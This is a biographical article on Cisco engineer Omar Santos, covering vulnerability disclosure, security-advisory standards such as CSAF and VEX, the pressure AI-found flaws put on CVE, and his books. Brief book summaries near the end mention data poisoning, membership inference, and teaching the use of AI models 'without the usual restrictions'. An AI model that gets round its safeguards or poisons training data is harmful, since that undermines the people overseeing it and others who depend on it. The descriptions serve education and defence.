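# Omar Santos: from Cisco's product security team to AI security standards

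## His career at Cisco and the work of a product security team

Omar Santos is a Distinguished Engineer at Cisco, the American maker of routers, switches and firewalls, where he leads research on AI security. Before that he spent more than a decade on the company's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT), which investigates security flaws in Cisco's products and discloses them publicly. He also chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format that lets software read security advisories, and co-chairs the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that writes guidance on protecting AI systems.

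His career matters to AI security because AI models now find software flaws faster than vendors are used to handling them. In 2026 Cisco used several AI models to scan 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks. Cisco estimated that this would once have taken about eight years, according to Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026). People still have to decide which findings are dangerous, get them fixed and warn customers without helping attackers. Santos learned to do this work at PSIRT, and companies that sell AI systems need the same skills.

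### From the Marine Corps to AI security

Santos started in security in the US Marine Corps. Pearson's author profile, *Omar Santos*, says he helped provide secure communications between troops in the mid-1990s. Cisco's profile, also titled *Omar Santos*, adds that he deployed, tested and maintained C4I (command, control, communications, computer and intelligence) systems. He has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Cornell University and, according to Duke University's profile *Omar Santos*, graduate certificates in data science and cybersecurity from Harvard. The profiles don't date the degree or the certificates, and most such text comes from Santos or his employer, so this is the least certain part of the record.

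Duke University says Santos has spent more than 25 years at Cisco, which suggests he joined around 2000. He worked in the Technical Assistance Center, which helps customers with faults and configuration, and in the World Wide Security Practice. An early Cisco biography says he held the title of technical leader in both and built secure networks for large companies, the Marine Corps and the Department of Defense.

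Santos was an incident manager at PSIRT by 29 November 2010, when Cisco (2010) opened a question session with him on its customer forum. The session ran until 10 December. One customer asked how a "security advisory" differed from a "security response". Santos answered that an advisory covers a significant flaw that requires the customer to upgrade or take some other action, while a response deals with a milder problem or a claim already made in public. Another question was what the severity scores in the advisories meant. He was still explaining the same things to reporters five years later.

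His next titles are harder to date. Safari Books Online's *About the Authors* describes him as PSIRT's technical leader, guiding other incident managers through their investigations. On 17 September 2015, TechZone360's *Attack on Cisco Routers Proves That Barbarians Can, Have and Will Circumvent* (2015) still described him as an incident manager, but on 5 October eWeek's *Cisco Redefines How It Manages, Communicates Security Issues* (2015) described him as a principal engineer. He had the same title that December in Kerner's *Cisco Opens Up Vulnerability Disclosure With OpenVuln API* (2015), where he introduced the API, a service for fetching Cisco's advisories automatically. He may have been promoted between the September and October articles, or TechZone360 may have copied an out-of-date signature.

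Santos probably became a Distinguished Engineer in the second half of 2023, and the word "AI" probably entered his job title in the same period. OASIS Open, a consortium that writes technical standards, described him as a principal engineer when it announced his election to its board on 6 July, in *OASIS Welcomes Prominent Board Members from Cisco, Microsoft, and University of Oslo* (2023). On 14 December, it described him as a Distinguished Engineer in "AI Security Research and Operations", in *OASIS Launches Initiative to Standardize Machine-Readable End-of-Life Information Exchange* (2023). Cisco's blog can't narrow the dates further because it shows a recent title above all his posts, including one from 2012.

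Distinguished Engineer is a senior technical rank at Cisco. Cisco's 2025 job posting, *Distinguished Engineer (AI Team)*, required a bachelor's degree and fifteen years' experience. The duties included advising senior management on technical questions and leading work on standards, open source and research. In a Cisco blog post from around 2018, Carlos Pignataro, who gained the rank in 2007, counted about 180 holders across the company. Bayraktar (2019), in *Not for the Faint of Heart*, described the rank as recognition for both technical innovation and maturity as a leader. Only the Cisco Fellows appear to be a more select group, with 20 members in Cisco's count (2021).

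### How a PSIRT turns a report into an advisory

Cisco created its Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) in about 1995. In *The PSIRT Services Framework* (2019), a post on Cisco's blog, Santos traced the team to a decision by the company's leadership to tell customers openly about flaws that could put them at risk. He added that Cisco itself finds most of the flaws it discloses, and that customers, independent researchers and other companies report the rest.

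When a report arrives, PSIRT restricts it to the people who need it and gives it a provisional severity score, often before anyone has reproduced the fault. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale up to 10 maintained by FIRST, the international association of incident response teams. According to Cisco's *CVSS Usage Within Cisco*, incident managers usually take the reports with the highest scores first, and one of them starts immediately if the score is high and a worm could exploit the flaw. The next free manager may have to take an old minor report before a newer, more serious one so that minor reports don't wait forever.

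The manager who takes the case works with the person who reported the flaw to establish whether it is real, what causes it and which products have it. A second manager checks the score. If the two managers disagree, they have to settle on one score before publication.

That number is mostly the "Base" score, which measures the flaw's technical severity. CVSS also has a "Temporal" score, which changes as the situation around the flaw develops, and an "Environmental" score, which only the customer can work out because it depends on the network in which the product sits. A flaw with a Base score of 8 may be an emergency for one company and a routine upgrade for another. Since October 2015 Cisco has also translated the score into a Security Impact Rating: critical from 9.0, high from 7.0, medium from 4.0 and low below that. Santos told eWeek that the rating would also give a fairer picture of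 risk where the formula missed something, and PSIRT can adjust it for that reason.

A CVE identifier is a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name. Cisco can issue these numbers itself, from a block that the non-profit MITRE sets aside for it. Under its *Security Vulnerability Policy*, Cisco assigns a number only after it has confirmed the flaw, which gives the company considerable say over what counts as one.

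The repair tends to be slow because engineers may have to build it into every supported version of the software on every supported device. Cisco normally waits to publish until enough patches or workarounds exist. It asks the finder to keep quiet until then and offers public credit on publication. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder and vendor agree when and how to publish so that customers learn of the problem when they can do something about it. When several vendors share a flaw, they need a common publication date, and Cisco works through an outside coordination centre. In January 2017, Santos wrote in support of draft guidelines from FIRST for such cases.

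Cisco's position on bug bounties, which are payments to people who report vulnerabilities, has changed. In October 2015, Santos told eWeek that the company's "general philosophy" was not to pay for reports, and that it preferred to spend the money on its own testers. By July 2023, OASIS Open listed bug bounties among his areas of work, and Cisco now has bounty programmes.

The last step is the security advisory, a public notice that names the flaw, the affected products and the releases that fix it. Cisco sends it to customers and the public at the same time and leaves out details that would help someone build an attack. When a flaw is already public or attackers are already using it, Cisco departs from its usual order and issues the warning before the fix, as it explained on its blog.

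In July 2026 Cisco changed this routine because AI had increased both the number of findings and how quickly they arrive. Under *Cisco's Transition to a Risk-Based Vulnerability Disclosure Model*, Cisco plans to publish advisories on the first and third Wednesday of each month and name the affected products seven days in advance. It groups flaws of the same type under one "umbrella" CVE number, which carries the score of the worst flaw in the group. The schedule helps customers plan, but they get less detail. In 2019 Santos had written that Cisco disclosed flaws regardless of who found them or how. Lower-risk flaws, including those that Cisco finds itself, may now get a less detailed description. Cisco issued the new rules in the company's name, so it is unclear how much Santos contributed to them.

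### The Shadow Brokers leak

In August 2016, PSIRT had to respond to attack code that became public before Cisco had a fix. On 13 August, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted files online, and the story made headlines two days later, Softpedia reported. The group said it had taken the files from the Equation Group, a hacking operation that security researchers widely link to the US National Security Agency. It released a sample, dated about 2013 or earlier, and offered to auction the rest for up to a million bitcoin. The sample contained working attack tools for equipment from several manufacturers, including Cisco and its competitor Fortinet.

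Santos published *The Shadow Brokers EPICBANANA and EXTRABACON Exploits* on Cisco's blog on 17 August 2016, two days after the company learned of the leak. Three of the leaked tools, EXTRABACON, EPICBANANA and JETPLOW, targeted Cisco firewalls: the Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), the older PIX line and a firewall module for larger switches and routers.

EXTRABACON used a flaw that was new to Cisco, which became CVE-2016-6366. The flaw was in the firewall's code for SNMP, a protocol that administrators use to monitor equipment, and it could let an attacker crash the device or take it over. Every release of the ASA software had it, and Cisco's advisory (2016) listed affected products from physical appliances to virtual firewalls. To use it, though, an attacker had to know a password-like setting and reach the firewall through a connection on which the owner had switched SNMP on. An independent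 note, DShield's *Cisco ASA SNMP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, rated the chance of a successful attack as low for anyone who had set up the device securely.

EPICBANANA exploited a flaw that Cisco had fixed in 2011, and the attacker also needed a valid password. Cisco still issued a formal advisory, in Santos's words "to increase its visibility with our customers", a phrase that Fortune (2016) quoted the next day. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2016-6367, dates from the year of the leak, which suggests that Cisco had originally treated the flaw as an ordinary bug. If so, customers had little reason to hurry with the upgrade. JETPLOW was a version of EPICBANANA that stayed on the device after the first break-in. According to Santos, newer models could block it because they check Cisco's digital signature on their software each time they start.

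Besides the post, Cisco published advisories on EXTRABACON and EPICBANANA on 17 August, along with a page that collected its response to the leak. The first version of the EXTRABACON advisory is timed at 18:45 UTC (Cisco, 2016). Talos, Cisco's threat research group, supplied a rule that customers could use to detect the attack on their networks. The first releases that fixed EXTRABACON came out by 24 August, so for about a week customers could only detect the attack or restrict access. Cisco disclosed the flaw before it had a fix under the exception in its policy, and silence would probably have gained little because anyone could download the tool. Canada's cyber incident response centre (CCIRC) issued its own alert, *Cisco ASA SNMP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2016), on 18 August.

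On 19 August Santos updated his post with an entry on another leaked tool, BENIGNCERTAIN, which worked against early versions of PIX. Cisco had stopped supporting PIX in 2009 but investigated anyway, out of concern for customers who still used it. The entry reported no new flaws in current products so far. Cisco's researchers later studied BENIGNCERTAIN further and found a related flaw in IOS, IOS XE and IOS XR, the operating systems that run its routers and switches. The flaw could let an outsider read parts of a device's memory, which might contain confidential information. An update to the post on 21 September reported the flaw, linked to an advisory and acknowledged that no workaround existed. Two further entries, on 13 and 20 April 2017, covered new releases by the Shadow Brokers, in which Cisco had found nothing new that affected its products.

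The trade press liked Cisco's response. Softpedia thought the company had behaved "very professionally", and eWeek's *Cisco, Fortinet Warn of Shadow Brokers' Zero-Day Flaw Risks* credited the clarity of the post to the disclosure reforms of the previous October. Both were judging the explanation, which was largely Santos's work. He wrote the post and tried EXTRABACON on a firewall in his own lab, while other people at Cisco built the fixes and the detection rules. He attributed the September discovery to "Cisco security researchers" without naming them.

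### SYNful Knock and Vault 7

A year earlier, with SYNful Knock, he had to explain an attack on Cisco routers that involved no flaw in them. Mandiant, a division of the security company FireEye, announced on 15 September 2015 that it had found altered operating software on 14 routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India (Kerner, 2015, *Cisco Routers Compromised by Malicious Code Injection Attack*). FireEye's chief executive called such a break-in "the ultimate spying tool". Santos took a calmer tone the same day in a post on Cisco's blog, *SYNful Knock: Detecting and Mitigating Cisco IOS Software Attacks*. The intruders had needed an administrator's password or physical access to the router, so there was nothing to patch. He advised customers to secure their devices, monitor them, record their normal behaviour and investigate any departure from it. Two days later, in a second post,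 he repeated more bluntly that the attack had not exploited a flaw in Cisco's products. A third post followed on 20 September, according to Cisco's dated list of his posts. PSIRT confirmed that the attack used no product flaw, Talos wrote the detection rule, and a longer technical history on Cisco's blog placed SYNful Knock last in a series of attacks on the company's routers.

With Vault 7, by contrast, Cisco had almost nothing to examine. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks published more than 8,700 files that it said came from the US Central Intelligence Agency (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). The files described hacking tools, but WikiLeaks withheld the tools themselves. Cisco's response appears under Santos's name and photograph, but its first line credits a colleague, Dario Ciccarone. Based on the documents, Ciccarone (2017) wrote that malware seemed to exist for several families of Cisco routers and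 switches, and that its makers had worked to hide it and to keep it from crashing the device. He added that Cisco could do little about specific flaws until the code appeared. Cisco's researchers searched the parts of its software that the files alluded to and within ten days found a serious flaw in IOS and IOS XE that could let an outsider restart a device or run commands on it. PSIRT published an advisory on 17 March and told customers to switch off Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, which closed the route that an attacker would need.

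## Making security advisories readable by machines

Cisco wrote its Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 advisories for people to read. Someone at each customer had to read the notice, work out which of the customer's devices ran an affected release, and decide what to do. Other vendors' notices had different layouts, so customers had to repeat the work for each one. By 2015 Cisco was sending advisories through web pages, email lists and RSS feeds, which delivered the text faster, but customers still had to read it. Santos gave Kerner the example of a service provider with a million Cisco devices that needs to know quickly which ones to update.

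### The openVuln API and its two formats

Cisco first addressed this problem with the openVuln API, which it launched on 14 December 2015. A customer's program could request an advisory and receive the affected versions, CVE identifiers and severity scores as separate, labelled fields. The service provider could then show each of its teams only the relevant notices.

A reader of Cisco's launch post asked what this offered a company that already ran a vulnerability scanner. Santos replied that the customer would get the information as soon as it was published, before the scanner makers did, and that the scanner makers could use the same feed. About a year later Cisco added searches by product and by date. It also added a query for IOS, its router software. Given a release, the query returned the critical and high-rated advisories and the first version that fixed each flaw, which an administrator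 would otherwise have had to work out by reading.

The API used two formats. The Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework (CVRF) held the advisory itself in XML, which labels each part of a text so that software can find it. Definitions in the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language (OVAL), which MITRE created, let a scanner test whether a device had the vulnerable version or setting.

CVRF came out of the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI), a non-profit in which Cisco worked with Juniper, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and other large vendors. Cisco was one of the main contributors. But one company's API only helps with that company's products, and Santos told Kerner the next step was getting more vendors to adopt the same standards.

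### From CVRF to an international standard

In October 2016 CVRF moved to a new technical committee at OASIS Open, the standards consortium. In OASIS Open's *OASIS Board Member Spotlight Series*, Santos says that he brought it there from ICASI and that it was renamed the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF). Cisco's biography of him also credits his work with leading to the later ISO standard. Both accounts come from Santos or his employer, and the specification is the joint work of a committee that includes people from Huawei, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat. By 2025 he was co-chairing the committee with Justin Murphy of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

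The committee began with a modest revision, CVRF 1.2, in 2017. CSAF 2.0 was a larger change that replaced XML with JSON, a lighter format common in web software, and introduced "profiles" for different kinds of notice, such as an incident response or an informational advisory. Santos explained on Cisco's community site that a profile can require more fields but can never remove or override a requirement of the profile it builds on. A program that can process the base document can therefore process all of them.

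CSAF 2.0 also has each publisher put a small file in a standard place on its website. The file identifies the publisher and points to its advisories, so a program can collect advisories from many vendors without custom code for each. Cisco published in both CSAF and CVRF for a time and planned to stop supporting CVRF at the end of 2023.

OASIS ratified CSAF 2.0 in November 2022 and then submitted it to the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It is now ISO/IEC 20153:2025. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) v2.0 Specification* (2025) gives 20 February 2025 as the publication date. Clark, OASIS's general counsel, told the OASIS committee on 5 March in *ISO page for possible future CSAF* (2025). OASIS Open did not announce the standard publicly until 20 May, in *OASIS Common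 Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025), so some accounts date it to May. This first edition adopts version 2.0, and the OASIS committee continues to maintain it.

### What a CSAF document contains

A CSAF advisory consists mainly of data about the document, a tree of products and a list of vulnerabilities. For example, an advisory that Cisco (2026) published on 25 March concerns a flaw in the web page that administrators use to manage applications on devices running IOS XE. An attacker who could already log in could plant malicious code in the page, and the code would run when another user opened it.

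The document data include the advisory's title, its publisher, a unique identifier, the dates of publication and last update, and a revision history. A program can use these to check whether it has already received the advisory and whether anything has changed.

The product tree lists the products the advisory covers. Its branches usually run from vendor to product to version, and each version has its own identifier. The tree can also record that one product contains another, such as a firewall that includes a particular software library.

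Each entry in the vulnerabilities part describes one flaw, normally with its CVE number, the type of weakness and a severity score. It also groups the product identifiers from the tree by status, such as affected or fixed, and attaches remedies to them. The customer's software compares the tree with its inventory and raises an alert only where it finds a match. This comparison is easy to get wrong because the inventory and the vendor may use different names for the same product. CSAF has optional fields for standard product identifiers to reduce the problem, but these identifiers help only if both sides use them.

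### VEX and the flaw that doesn't matter

Most products contain code that their makers took from elsewhere. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those components, so when someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a scanner can flag every product that includes it. Many of the alerts will be false alarms, because a product can contain a faulty library without being open to attack through it. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), one of CSAF's profiles, lets the vendor say which products are at risk, using four statuses.

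| Status | What the vendor tells customers | What the CSAF document must add |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | We don't know yet | Nothing |
| Not affected | This flaw requires no action in this product | A reason, as a standard code or in words |
| Affected | You should act | What to do, such as upgrading or applying a workaround |
| Fixed | This version contains the repair | Nothing |

Suppose a router's management page uses an image library to draw its charts. A researcher finds a flaw in the part of the library that opens TIFF files, and customers' scanners find the library in the router's SBOM and raise an alert. The vendor first publishes the status "under investigation". Its engineers trace how the router uses the library and find that it draws only PNG images and never calls the TIFF code. The vendor changes the status to "not affected" and adds the standard label for cases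 where the product never executes the vulnerable code. The scanners read the new file and close the alert, so customers don't have to schedule an upgrade.

The status applies to a particular version. If the next release lets administrators upload TIFF files, that release is "affected" while the older one stays "not affected". A later release with a repaired library is "fixed". Customers usually can't check the vendor's analysis themselves, so a mistaken "not affected" is worse than a missing statement because it suppresses a correct warning.

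Cisco's customers had to follow such changes by hand in December 2021, after researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. In the thread *Cisco ISE : CSCwa47133*, Prasad noticed that Cisco had moved its Identity Services Engine from the products under investigation to the vulnerable ones, and asked other users what that meant. After Cisco released a patch, another user asked whether a further Log4j flaw would require a second one, then worked out that it wouldn't, because the patch had removed the Java class at fault. Santos later confirmed in the thread that the class was completely removed. With VEX files, the customers' tools could have picked up at least the status changes and the fixed versions.

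Cisco has since worked on publishing this information for the third-party code in its products. At VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference, Sicaron's *Distributing Product Vulnerability Information* (2025) described an effort to gather it in one place.

### OpenEoX and end-of-support dates

An accurate advisory is of limited use to someone whose device will never get the fix. Cisco faced this problem in 2016, when one of the Shadow Brokers tools worked against PIX firewalls that the company had stopped supporting seven years earlier. Vendors publish end-of-support dates, but in different places and with different terms for the same stage.

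OpenEoX is meant to give those dates a common machine-readable format for hardware and for commercial and open-source software. Santos describes himself as its founder in *About Omar*, and he told OASIS Open that he started the work before deciding it needed the consortium's backing. He convened the technical committee and became its co-chair. OASIS called for participants in September 2023 and announced the project that December.

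OpenEoX has moved slowly. In April 2025 OASIS Open (2025) published a white paper with use cases, common problems and a plan for the format. A year later OWASP's *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (2026) still described OpenEoX as in development. The format defines separate milestones for a product's release, the last day a customer can buy it and the end of its security support. Separating them is useful because a product can stay on sale, or in use, after its maker has stopped fixing it. OWASP presents a second project, the Common Lifecycle Enumeration, as complementary, but vendors and toolmakers now have two new efforts to follow when people in the field wanted one.

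### Offices at FIRST and OASIS

Santos has also held posts in the organisations where vendors agree on such practices. Cisco's biography lists him as co-chair of the PSIRT special interest group at FIRST but gives no dates. In a post on why vulnerability reports were rising, he wrote that the industry had moved on from counting vulnerabilities and was now developing "maturity models" of how companies find, investigate, fix and disclose them.

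McGrath (2023), then chief operating officer of OASIS, announced that members had elected Santos to a two-year term on the board and that the new directors would take their seats on 14 June 2023. The term ended in mid-2025. Janssen (2025), in *Announcing the Results of the 2025 OASIS Board Elections*, wrote on 11 July that the next directors "will" take their seats on 24 June, which had already passed, so he probably meant 24 July. On 24 July, OASIS Open thanked Santos as one of three departing directors in *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025). Cisco's biography of Santos and his own website have continued to call him a board member.

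### Who uses CSAF

Cisco now publishes every advisory in CSAF, according to a Cisco community profile. Microsoft said in the ISO announcement that it also publishes CSAF advisories, and Cyware, a security software company, said its products read them. CISA has named widespread adoption of CSAF as one of three critical steps for improving how organisations manage vulnerabilities.

These statements come from supporters, most of whom helped write the standard. They show that big suppliers produce the files but give little evidence of how many customers have software that uses them. Reuse by outsiders is better evidence. A public vulnerability database imported the March 2026 advisory on IOS XE directly from Cisco's CSAF feed, which is the kind of exchange between unconnected organizations that the format is for.

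CSAF's complexity is the obvious obstacle to wider use. A publisher has to maintain a tree of its products, give a status for each version and host the files in the prescribed way. Cisco has staff for this, but a volunteer who maintains one open-source library does not. OpenVEX, a rival format, is deliberately minimal, for people who only want to state whether a flaw affects a product. CSAF's base profile requires much less than its specialised ones, and Santos directs readers to free tools that make the files easier to write. Someone still has to investigate every product before filling in its status.

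### The CVE funding scare

All these formats depend on organisations using the same name for the same flaw. The CVE program, which catalogues those names, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that MITRE, which runs the program under a contract with the US government, had warned that the contract would expire on 16 April. CISA found money at the last minute and extended the contract by eleven months. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* put the value of the agreement at $57.8 million.

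Cisco published *The Need for a Strong CVE Program* in response. Santos almost certainly wrote it, since a reader's comment thanks "Omar" for it. He pointed out that Cisco's own disclosure process is older than CVE and could continue without it. But he expected the loss of CVE to seriously harm open-source software, where developers, maintainers and users rely on CVE numbers as a common way to refer to flaws. He argued that reports would become inconsistent and patches would come later. He welcomed both the extension and the new CVE Foundation, which aims to end the program's reliance on a single sponsor.

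### More flaws than the system can name

A year later, AI put new pressure on CVE. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies, including Cisco, early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. To Anthropic's knowledge, the projects had patched 97 of them, about 6 per cent, and 88 of those had a CVE number or a GitHub advisory. Repair had fallen far behind discovery, though some of the reports were recent and coordinated disclosure takes time.

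That May, a Cisco post, "When AI Finds Faster Than Humans Can Patch", argued that the system of assigning one number to each flaw could not keep up. *Vulnerability Debt Repayment* (2026), the notes to the security podcast Security Now!, quoted the post at length without naming its author. Santos very probably wrote it, since its opening words appear on the same Cisco community profile as the reply about Log4Shell that he posted under his own name.

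Santos's argument starts from the growing number of CVEs. The program issued 321 CVE numbers in 1999 and nearly 29,000 in 2023, and a forecast made before Anthropic's announcement gave a median of about 59,000 for 2026. An AI model might find 300 related bugs in one pass through a piece of software. Santos argued that 300 separate notices would overwhelm the people who have to respond, and proposed a "Vulnerability Class Report" that describes the whole group. The report would have its own identifier, and each bug would keep a CVE number beneath it. Administrators could act on the group while researchers and scanners looked up individual bugs. He also wanted CVE records written for software first and human readers second, which applies the principle of CSAF to the CVE catalogue.

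Santos was also concerned about speed. According to the post, the median time for a company to install a patch was about 20 days, but attackers had exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, within 20 hours of its advisory, using only the advisory's description to build the attack. Santos concluded that companies need to install urgent patches automatically, with staged rollouts and a way to reverse them.

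The podcast's host agreed that CVE needed modernising but disagreed about the long term. He saw the flood as old flaws that vendors were finally fixing, and he expected much cleaner code afterwards. He worried more about network equipment whose owners rarely update it. If he is right, the case for redesigning CVE around permanent growth is weaker, though CVE still has to process the backlog. In July the CVE Program held a public forum on the problem, and *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) records that it asked where existing workflows were under strain and which changes would help most.

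### Cisco's new disclosure policy

Cisco changed its own practice without waiting for the program to change. In May 2026 Russ Smoak, a vice president for information security, announced on Cisco's blog that the company would no longer publish individual advisories for flaws it had found itself and judged less likely to cause harm, even if their severity scores would previously have qualified them for one. Cisco would instead tell customers which releases contained general security fixes.

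The twice-monthly schedule and the "umbrella" CVE numbers followed in July. In his June post, Smoak said Cisco would prioritize this repair work over new features in the affected products. He promised individual CVE numbers for flaws that required special action from customers or that attackers were already using.

The umbrella numbers resemble Santos's class reports, but he wanted every bug to keep its own number under the group's identifier, and Cisco's hardening releases generally have only the group's number. *A CVE is no longer one bug*, a post by the network services company Everywan, examined four of the resulting advisories from August 2026. They contained 21 CVE numbers, five with the maximum score of 10.0, and didn't include the number of bugs each one covered. Everywan accepted Cisco's reasons and liked the predictable schedule, but objected that a company's count of open CVEs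 no longer meant what it had the year before and could no longer be compared across vendors.

Its more serious objection is that an umbrella number doesn't reveal which features are involved, so customers can't tell whether a flaw affects them, which is the question VEX exists to answer. Customers can normally ignore a flaw if they have switched off the vulnerable feature. Without knowing which feature that is, they have to assume the worst and install the whole release. Cisco recommends doing that anyway, so the missing detail matters little to customers who can upgrade quickly. But customers who can't upgrade for months need it to work out which of the flaws matter on their own networks.

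## Books, courses and the DEF CON Red Team Village

Santos published his first book for network engineers in October 2005, five years before he answered customers' questions about advisories on Cisco's forum. He began with manuals for Cisco products, then wrote guides to Cisco's certification exams, and now writes mainly about AI and hacking.

### Manuals for Cisco equipment

*Cisco ASA* (Santos and Frahim, 2005) explains how to install and run the Adaptive Security Appliance, then a new product that combined a firewall with intrusion prevention and virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted private traffic over public lines. The book gives sample configurations for each feature and shows how to trace faults. It also covers setting up SNMP, through which EXTRABACON later attacked these firewalls. Frahim and Santos published the second edition in December 2009, and Andrew Ossipov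 joined them for the third in 2014.

The next book, *Cisco Network Admission Control, Volume II* (Frahim, Santos and White, 2006), described a Cisco system that checks whether a device has the required patches before letting it connect. It covered installations at a small, a medium-sized and a large company. eWeek's *Cisco Wrote the Book on NAC* (2007) reviewed the book together with the first volume, which other Cisco authors had written.

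*End-to-End Network Security* (2007), which Santos wrote alone while he was a senior network security engineer at Cisco, comes closest to his later work. It sets out six steps for handling an attack: preparation, identification, classification, traceback (finding where the attack came from), reaction and postmortem. It also explains how to set up a response team and how to read the Base, Temporal and Environmental scores that PSIRT uses.

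Rothke's review for the technology site Slashdot, *End-to-End Network Security*, gave the book a 9 and praised the chapters on incidents. He noticed that Santos had confused encryption standards with encryption algorithms, and warned that people without Cisco equipment would find the book too focused on it. Dark Reading's *Real Security Means Securing Every Point* said the book would help anyone defending a network, "to a point, whatever hardware it rests upon". Both assessments are fair, since the advice on organising a response applies to any equipment but most of the configuration commands don't. One Slashdot reader objected to the title because end-to-end security has to start with the machines at each end. Santos gave those machines only a short section in the chapter on preparation.

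### Exam guides and video courses

Cisco certifies engineers through numbered exams, and Santos has written study guides for several of them. Two were for Cyber Ops, a qualification for people who watch networks for attacks and respond to them. He wrote the SECFND 210-250 guide with Joseph Muniz and Stefano De Crescenzo, and Cisco Press also lists a SECOPS 210-255 guide by Santos and Muniz. His SCOR 350-701 guide covers the core exam for the CCNP and CCIE security qualifications, which are more advanced. These books go out of date when Cisco revises an exam. The second edition of the SCOR guide has "2023 Update" in its title, and Santos wrote another guide for a later exam, CyberOps Associate.

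Cisco Press also lists eight of his video courses, at discounted prices from about $160 to $320. Three prepare students for exams, and one covers Cisco's Firepower and malware protection products. The other four belong to his *Art of Hacking* series, which teaches penetration testing, or breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The series covers web applications, wireless networks, mobile phones and whole companies. Ron Taylor, a Cisco colleague who had also been a PSIRT incident manager, co-presented one course in the series and the SCOR course.

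Santos also teaches *Ethical Hacking, Pen Testing, Red Teaming and Bug Hunting Deep Dive*, a two-day live class from Pearson with demonstrations, homework labs and a walkthrough of a real penetration test. He told Pearson that beginners should pick the area they care about most and combine reading with practice "all the time".

### Beyond the Algorithm

Santos wrote *The AI Revolution in Networking, Cybersecurity, and Emerging Technologies* with Samer Salam and Hazim Dahir. He went further into the risks of AI in *Beyond the Algorithm*, written with Petar Radanliev, a researcher at the University of Oxford, and published on 30 January 2024. Santos and Radanliev start from the view that programming knowledge alone is not enough to judge AI's effects, and they draw on law and philosophy as well as cybersecurity.

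*Beyond the Algorithm* (Cisco Press, 2024) has about 94 pages on security, 42 on privacy and ethics, and 28 on the law, according to its table of contents. The security chapters describe the main ways to attack an AI system. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. In membership inference, the attacker queries a trained model to work out whether a particular person's record was among those examples. If the model learned from a hospital's records, the attack can reveal that someone was a patient there without anyone breaking into the hospital's database. Attacks like this are a good reason to cover security and privacy in one book.

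The book illustrates such attacks with an invented medical system called FakeMedAI and introduces MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI. It also covers AI BOMs, the equivalent of an SBOM for AI systems. It describes two privacy techniques, differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The chapter on law discusses who is liable when an AI system does harm.

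getAbstract's *Beyond the Algorithm* rated the book 8, described it as a non-technical overview and recommended it for beginners. That seems right, because the authors cover a great deal in little space. The chapter on attacks has only about a page on defences, though a later chapter returns to them, and the section on red-teaming AI models takes up less than a page.

### Redefining Hacking

A year later Santos returned to red teaming in *Redefining Hacking* (Santos, Lazzara and Thurner, 2025), a 608-page book published on 14 March that also covers bug bounty hunting and has supporting material on GitHub. Savannah Lazzara and Wesley Thurner both test companies' defences by attacking them. Thurner explained in a podcast (transcript in Garrison, 2026, *Episode 7*) that a penetration tester tries to find as many weaknesses as possible, while a red team pursues one objective, such as reaching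 a particular set of data, by whatever route works.

The contents of his first book and this one show how far his subject moved in twenty years.

| Subject | *Cisco ASA*, 2005 | *Redefining Hacking*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | One family of Cisco firewalls | Web applications, Windows and Linux networks, AI systems |
| Attacks | A section of the first chapter | Most of the book |
| Login systems | How to configure them | How to get past them |
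| Social engineering (tricking people) | Not listed | A chapter, together with physical break-ins |
| AI | Not listed | Two of the eleven chapters |

*End-to-End Network Security* stands between them: Santos included penetration testing in 2007 but gave it only about three pages.

Help Net Security's reviewer recommended *Redefining Hacking* to anyone who wants to understand offensive security and found no faults in it. The reviewer called AI a major part of the book, but the two chapters on AI take up only about 76 of the 526 pages before the appendix. In those chapters, Santos and his colleagues explain how to build attack tools with AI, how to use models without the usual restrictions, and how to attack AI systems themselves. The rest of the book mostly covers conventional hacking.

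Those two chapters are also likely to go out of date fastest. In February 2026 Thurner said that AI made him perhaps 20 to 30 per cent more effective and that he didn't expect it to replace red teamers for a while. Two months later Cisco had access to Mythos, and Anthropic was soon reporting flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. Finding flaws is only part of a red teamer's job, but the book spends many pages teaching people to do it by hand.

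### How many books and papers?

Santos's biographies give different totals for his books and courses. An older Cisco Press biography lists more than 20 "books and video courses" combined. The Cisco Press biography for *Redefining Hacking* lists over 20 books and over 20 courses, while Duke University's and Cisco's biographies both list more than 25 books and 21 courses. He may have published more in between, or someone may have reported the combined total as the number of books alone.

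The publisher's pages list at least twelve separate books under Santos's name, or fifteen counting new editions. These figures are minimums because no single list is complete. Counting entries can also overstate the total. One Cisco Press page has 22 entries under his name but only eight books and eight courses, because electronic and "premium" versions are listed separately. A total of 25 is plausible if it includes new editions.

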